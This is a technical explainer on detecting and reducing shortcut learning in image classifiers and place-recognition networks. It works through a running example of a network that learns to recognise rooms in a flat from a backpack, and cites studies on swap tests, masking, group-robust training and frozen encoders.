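A swap can fail to change any answers even if the network uses the cue. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained networks on pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial cues that all pointed to the same answer. Changing one cue rarely changed the answer, because the other seven outweighed it. In three of five training runs, a test that counted changed answers detected none of the cues, while a test that measured changes in the network's scores detected all eight. The owner should therefore record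 the score for "study" as well as the answer.

The owner can check whether a swap test is sensitive enough by applying it to a network with a known shortcut. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) describes such a check for medical images, using networks trained on data with an increasingly strong artificial correlation. For the flat, the owner could paste a yellow square into the study frames, train a network on them and see whether moving the square to hallway photos changes the network's scores.

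The swap also helps estimate how many mistakes the backpack causes. On the fourth walk, the network got 48% of the 250 frames right, so it made about 122 more mistakes than it would have at 97%. If the backpack is visible in 40 of the hallway frames, it probably caused about 40 × 0.475 = 19 of those mistakes. Its absence from the study may have caused more, but most of the drop in accuracy could still have other causes, so removing the backpack might not solve the problem even if the swap test gives a clear result.

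### Count walks instead of frames

The accuracies on the four held-out walks were 80%, 72%, 56% and 48%. Their average is 64%, with a standard deviation s of 14.6 points. An approximate 95% range for the average accuracy over many such walks is

64 ± 3.18 × s/√4,

or 41% to 87%. The multiplier 3.18 is larger than the usual 1.96 because four walks give only a rough estimate of how much walks differ. Treating the 1,000 frames as independent would give 61% to 67%, which is far too narrow. Even the wider range is approximate, because the four networks shared much of their training data. It also applies only to the long-run average, and the accuracy on any single new walk could fall well outside it.

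Twelve walks with the same spread would narrow the range to about 9 points on either side. More frames from the same four walks would hardly change it. Kargın likewise calculated uncertainty by resampling whole statues, because photos of one statue often come from the same photographer and visit.

For the object swap, the unit of analysis is the scene. Suppose that, across the eight scenes, the red backpack produced 3, 4, 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 0 more "study" answers than the unfamiliar one. The same method then gives a range of 28 to 67 percentage points for the effect. Because the owner used one red backpack in one hallway, this range does not apply to other objects or rooms.

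### Add visits and compare them

The most direct remedy is to film the rooms on more days, because each new visit can break correlations that more frames from the same day would repeat. *Joint Multi-Condition Representation Modeling via Matrix Factorization for Visual Place Recognition* (Ismagilov, Majeed and colleagues, 2025) reports that using reference images from several conditions improved recall@1 by up to about 18% over using a single set.

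How much another visit helps depends on what it adds. *DisPlace* (Rajani, Milford and Fischer, 2026) tested existing networks on the Nordland railway films. The table shows recall@1 for winter photos with different reference images.

| Network | Summer only | Spring only | Fall, spring and summer: nearest image | Fall, spring and summer: DisPlace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosPlace | 40.8% | 56.0% | 57.5% | 73.5% |
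| SALAD | 61.5% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 85.5% |
| MegaLoc | 70.0% | 87.9% | 87.4% | 90.0% |

Searching all three seasons was much better than searching summer alone, but hardly different from searching spring alone. Someone who can make only one more visit should therefore choose conditions similar to those in which people will use the system. If nobody knows those conditions, several visits in different conditions are safer.

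DisPlace gets more out of the same images by comparing them. It looks for directions ω in the space of descriptors that make

(ωᵀS_B ω) / (ωᵀS_W ω)

as large as possible. S_B measures how much the average descriptors of different places vary, and S_W measures how much descriptors of the same place vary between visits. A direction that responds to snow varies a lot within each place, so it gets a low value. With only one visit per place, each descriptor equals the average for its place and S_W is zero. The ratio then contains no information about what will change.

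*Invariance methods* apply the same idea during training. For example, the well-known method of invariant risk minimisation looks for features that the same final layer can use equally well in every *environment*, such as every walk. The backpack indicates the study on three walks and the hallway on the fourth, so no single way of using it is best on all four, whereas the study's window indicates the study every time. If the owner had walked through the flat only once, the method would have no second environment for comparison.

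Other methods remove unwanted information from finished descriptors. Kim and colleagues tested three that reduce information about conditions such as night or winter, fitting each on 10% of a route and testing it on the rest. Two of them removed the directions that a linear classifier could use to identify the condition. These helped in more cases than the third, which simply standardised the descriptors and needed more data. All three require the condition of each image to be known. If each room was visited only once, removing everything that identifies the visit would also remove what identifies the room.

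The benefit of these methods also varies with the strength of the correlation. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compared methods that try to keep the label and the shortcut in separate parts of a network's representation. On handwritten digits, they brought no substantial benefit when the shortcut agreed with the label in up to 85% of cases. At 95% agreement, most improved the AUC by about 5 to 10%. Results on chest X-rays were more variable.

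For networks that learn from matching pairs, the owner can require the two images in each pair to come from different walks, a change that made a large difference in Pittsburgh. Without this rule, about a quarter of randomly chosen same-room pairs in the flat would come from the same walk. These pairs would have even more influence if training uses only the closest of several matching images, as in Pittsburgh, because the closest is usually a neighbouring frame. Non-matching images should come from the same walk as the query, so that the network cannot use differences in light between days to tell them apart from the query.

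### Mask objects that can move

Masking movable objects requires a way to decide which pixels belong to them, but not a second visit. Muñoz and Dexter ran an object detector on each image and discarded the distinctive points inside boxes around vehicles and people. In one configuration, accuracy in simulated streets rose from 69.5% to 74.2%. Where movable objects covered more than 30% of the image, it rose from 64.3% to 75.6%.

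The closest test to the flat is in *OpenFLAME* (2025), which presents a positioning system for augmented reality. The researchers mapped rooms at a university, then moved chairs and backpacks before taking new photos. Masking such objects reduced the average error in the camera's position by 14.4% and the 95th-percentile error by 21.1%. It did not improve the estimated viewing direction, whose 95th-percentile error rose by 2.5%. The system matches photos to a 3D map, so the test shows that masking helps with matching, but not that it stops a network from learning a shortcut.

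Another approach guides the network's attention without hiding any pixels. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to mark the parts of a camera image that matter for a robot's task. When they adapted a robot control model to a new task, they penalised attention that did not match these marks. The finished model used ordinary images and did not need the extra network.

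With the method, the share of successful attempts to assemble a drawer rose from 30% to 67% when unfamiliar furniture parts lay nearby. Another test is more like a temporally clustered dataset, because a cabinet door that was closed in all the training demonstrations was open in the test. The robot's success rate at putting clothes away there rose from 23% to 53%. Each percentage comes from 30 attempts. The method requires people to mark relevant regions in many images first, so in the flat someone would have to label walls, windows and built-in furniture.

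Masking can discard useful cues, such as a car that has stood in the same spot for years. *EfficientVPR* (2026) similarly notes that plants are a distraction in cities but can be essential for recognising suburban places. Muñoz and Dexter found that masking vehicles did not improve accuracy in Málaga, where many parked cars had not moved between passes. It did no harm either, as their system recognised all five returns to earlier streets with and without masking.

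The accuracy lost to masking depends on how much of the image the masks hide. *Consensus Capture in Reference-Based UAV Video Stabilization* (2026) tested nine ways of aligning drone images in scenes where nothing had moved. Masks covered about 3% of a typical frame and lowered mean average accuracy by at most 0.0024. The loss can be larger when masks hide more relevant detail. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) found that masking X-rays tightly around the lungs made classification worse, and that leaving a wider margin partly restored performance.

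With several visits, the owner can mask objects that have moved instead of everything that could move. Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple estimate of the chance that an object will be in the same place next time. If it was there on all four walks, the estimate is (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83%. After a single walk, the estimate is only 67%. The rule assumes that the walks are independent and that, before the first one, every probability of finding the object there was equally likely.

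Masks can also create a new cue, since a grey shape on the chair in the study still identifies the room. Adding similar masks at random to photos of every room makes this less likely. Many incidental cues also have no clear outline to mask. A detector may find the backpack, but it will probably miss an open cupboard door or the afternoon light on the wall.

### Give rare combinations more influence

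*Group-robust training* divides the data into groups such as "study with backpack" and "hallway with backpack". A common version, GroupDRO, adjusts the network to minimise

max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the sum covers the n_g images in group g. The network is therefore trained for its worst group instead of the average image. Another method, JTT, trains a network once, then trains a new one with more weight on the images that the first got wrong. It does not need group labels for the training images, but it usually needs them for the images used to choose its settings.

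*Last-layer retraining* keeps the features a network has learned and replaces only the layer that turns them into an answer. In DFR, one version of this method, researchers retrain that layer on a set with equally many images from every group. Alavi compared these methods with one that edits the training images so that known shortcuts no longer match the labels. The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

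| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | Cats and dogs with four shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| JTT | 80.6% | 71.2% | 0.2% |
| GroupDRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 34.4% |
| DFR | 92.2% | 86.9% | 43.6% |
| Exact edits of the shortcuts | 94.0% | 94.1% | 71.3% |

UrbanCars contains pictures of cars with two shortcuts, the background and an object near the car. In the last column, each of four artificial cues agreed with the label in 95% of the training images. The chance that all four disagreed with it was 0.05⁴, so the expected number of such images among 8,000 was 0.05. Group methods cannot give these images more weight if the training set contains none.

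The same limit applies to the flat after only one walk. With four walks, about 40 frames show the backpack in the hallway, but they all come from one visit. Giving them more weight may teach the network to recognise that visit rather than to ignore the backpack. Using the 20 room visits as groups removes the need to name the cue, but it protects the network's accuracy only on visits it has already seen.

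In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated reports that retraining the last layer helps even when the new data are as unbalanced as the old. They varied the ratio of rare to common groups from 0.05 to 1 in both the original and the retraining data. Retraining brought significant gains only when the groups were better balanced in the retraining data than in the original data. Methods that seemed to work without group labels did so mostly by balancing the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to images that were difficult for the network.

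The owner can create a balanced set by carrying the backpack through the flat and photographing every room with and without it. Retraining the last layer on these photos takes little compute, but it works only if the network already represents the rooms well. In Alavi's experiments, a version of the editing method that retrained only the last layer reached 95.7% on the worst group of a bird dataset when the network had been pretrained on ImageNet. It reached only 19.0% on the four-shortcut pictures with a network trained from scratch.

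### Start from a frozen encoder

If the owner freezes a pretrained *encoder* (the part of a network that turns an image into features), the encoder cannot learn to detect the backpack from the 1,000 frames. Freezing it requires no visit or group labels, and the loss of accuracy can be moderate. In *Beyond First-Order* (2026), a descriptor built from DINOv2 without further training reached a recall@1 of 86.7% on Pittsburgh photos. Training the encoder further raised this to 89.3%, and adding other trained parts raised it to 93.5%.

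A frozen encoder may still favour images from the same source. Kargın used several encoders to search for matching statues, first among all other photos and then excluding those by the query's photographer. DINOv2's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 81.8%. Removing the same number of photos at random instead lowered it to 84.5%, so most of the loss came from having fewer photos.

| Encoder | Additional loss from removing the same photographer |
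|---|---|
| CLIP | 13.2 points |
| SigLIP 2 | 6.2 points |
| DINOv2 | 2.6 points |
| DINOv3 | 1.7 points |

DINOv3's uncertainty range included zero, but newer encoders may still rely on incidental cues. Statues are compact objects, and photos by different people may still show the same surroundings. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with misleading images from the query's own drive, a method based on frozen DINOv2 failed on most queries. A final layer trained on the flat can also learn to use the backpack, because a general encoder is likely to represent backpacks too. The owner should therefore repeat the object swap with the finished model.

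### Removing one shortcut can expose another

Removing a shortcut can make some answers worse, which researchers call the *Whac-a-Mole effect*. In Alavi's simplified model, each cue adds to the correct answer's score if it supports that answer and subtracts if it misleads. Suppose the walls count for 2, the backpack for 1.5 and the light for 3. In a photo where only the light misleads, the total is 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, so the answer is correct. Without the backpack, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, so the answer is wrong.

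In this example, the backpack had been compensating for the light by accident, and the network relies on the light no more than before. If both cues mislead, removing the backpack raises the total from −2.5 to −1, which is still too low for a correct prediction. Alavi proved that in this model removing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst combination. The network gets every combination right once the walls outweigh the remaining shortcuts, so removing every shortcut is not always necessary.

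Experiments with bird photos showed the same pattern in a network that could use both the background and a watermark as shortcuts. Editing the training images to remove the link with the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photos where only the watermark was misleading, but raised it from 66.5% to 93.4% on the worst combination of background and watermark. Removing the link with the watermark instead lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% where only the background was misleading, but raised it to 85.8% on the worst combination. Removing both links raised accuracy on that combination to 98.2%.

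A known shortcut is still worth removing, even though such losses are possible. Repeating the held-out walks and the object swap after every change can help catch them. Results are best reported for each combination of cues, because an average could hide the new mistakes.

### When nobody can return

If the owner is still in the flat but cannot come back later, they can add variation before leaving by moving belongings between rooms, opening and closing the curtains, switching lamps on and off, and filming again with another phone. This gives the network counterexamples for the things they changed, but it does not show the rooms in another season or after months of use. Even a few old family photos or estate agent's pictures may serve as a second visit, because they show the rooms at a different time.

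If only the original photos are available, the owner can use a frozen encoder, mask movable objects, or edit those objects out. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) describes how to make pairs of street photos with and without vehicles and pedestrians. The study used the pairs to investigate how people perceive streets, so it does not show whether such pairs improve localisation.

Automatic edits also need checking. In Alavi's tests, edits made by an image generator raised accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds from 74.1% to 80.0%, compared with 94.0% for exact edits. Across three datasets, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had changed the background as intended. Edits that damage the relevant content are more harmful. When 5% of the edited bird photos showed the wrong kind of bird, accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4% in a test where only the background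 had been edited. An editing tool that replaces the study's window could have a similar effect.

General knowledge from language models can help a little. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained image networks to arrange classes to match written descriptions of them. Accuracy on photos of waterbirds against land backgrounds rose from 12.5% to 18.2%. Passing the image features through a frozen part of a language model raised it to 20.2%.

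With photos from a single visit, the owner can report how well the model recognises other frames from that visit. They can also report the result of an object swap if they can stage one or paste the object into photos convincingly. They should not give an accuracy for other days, claim that the model recognises the rooms independently of their contents, or say that a remedy has made it reliable on later visits. They also cannot use the random-split score to decide which of two models would work better on later visits.
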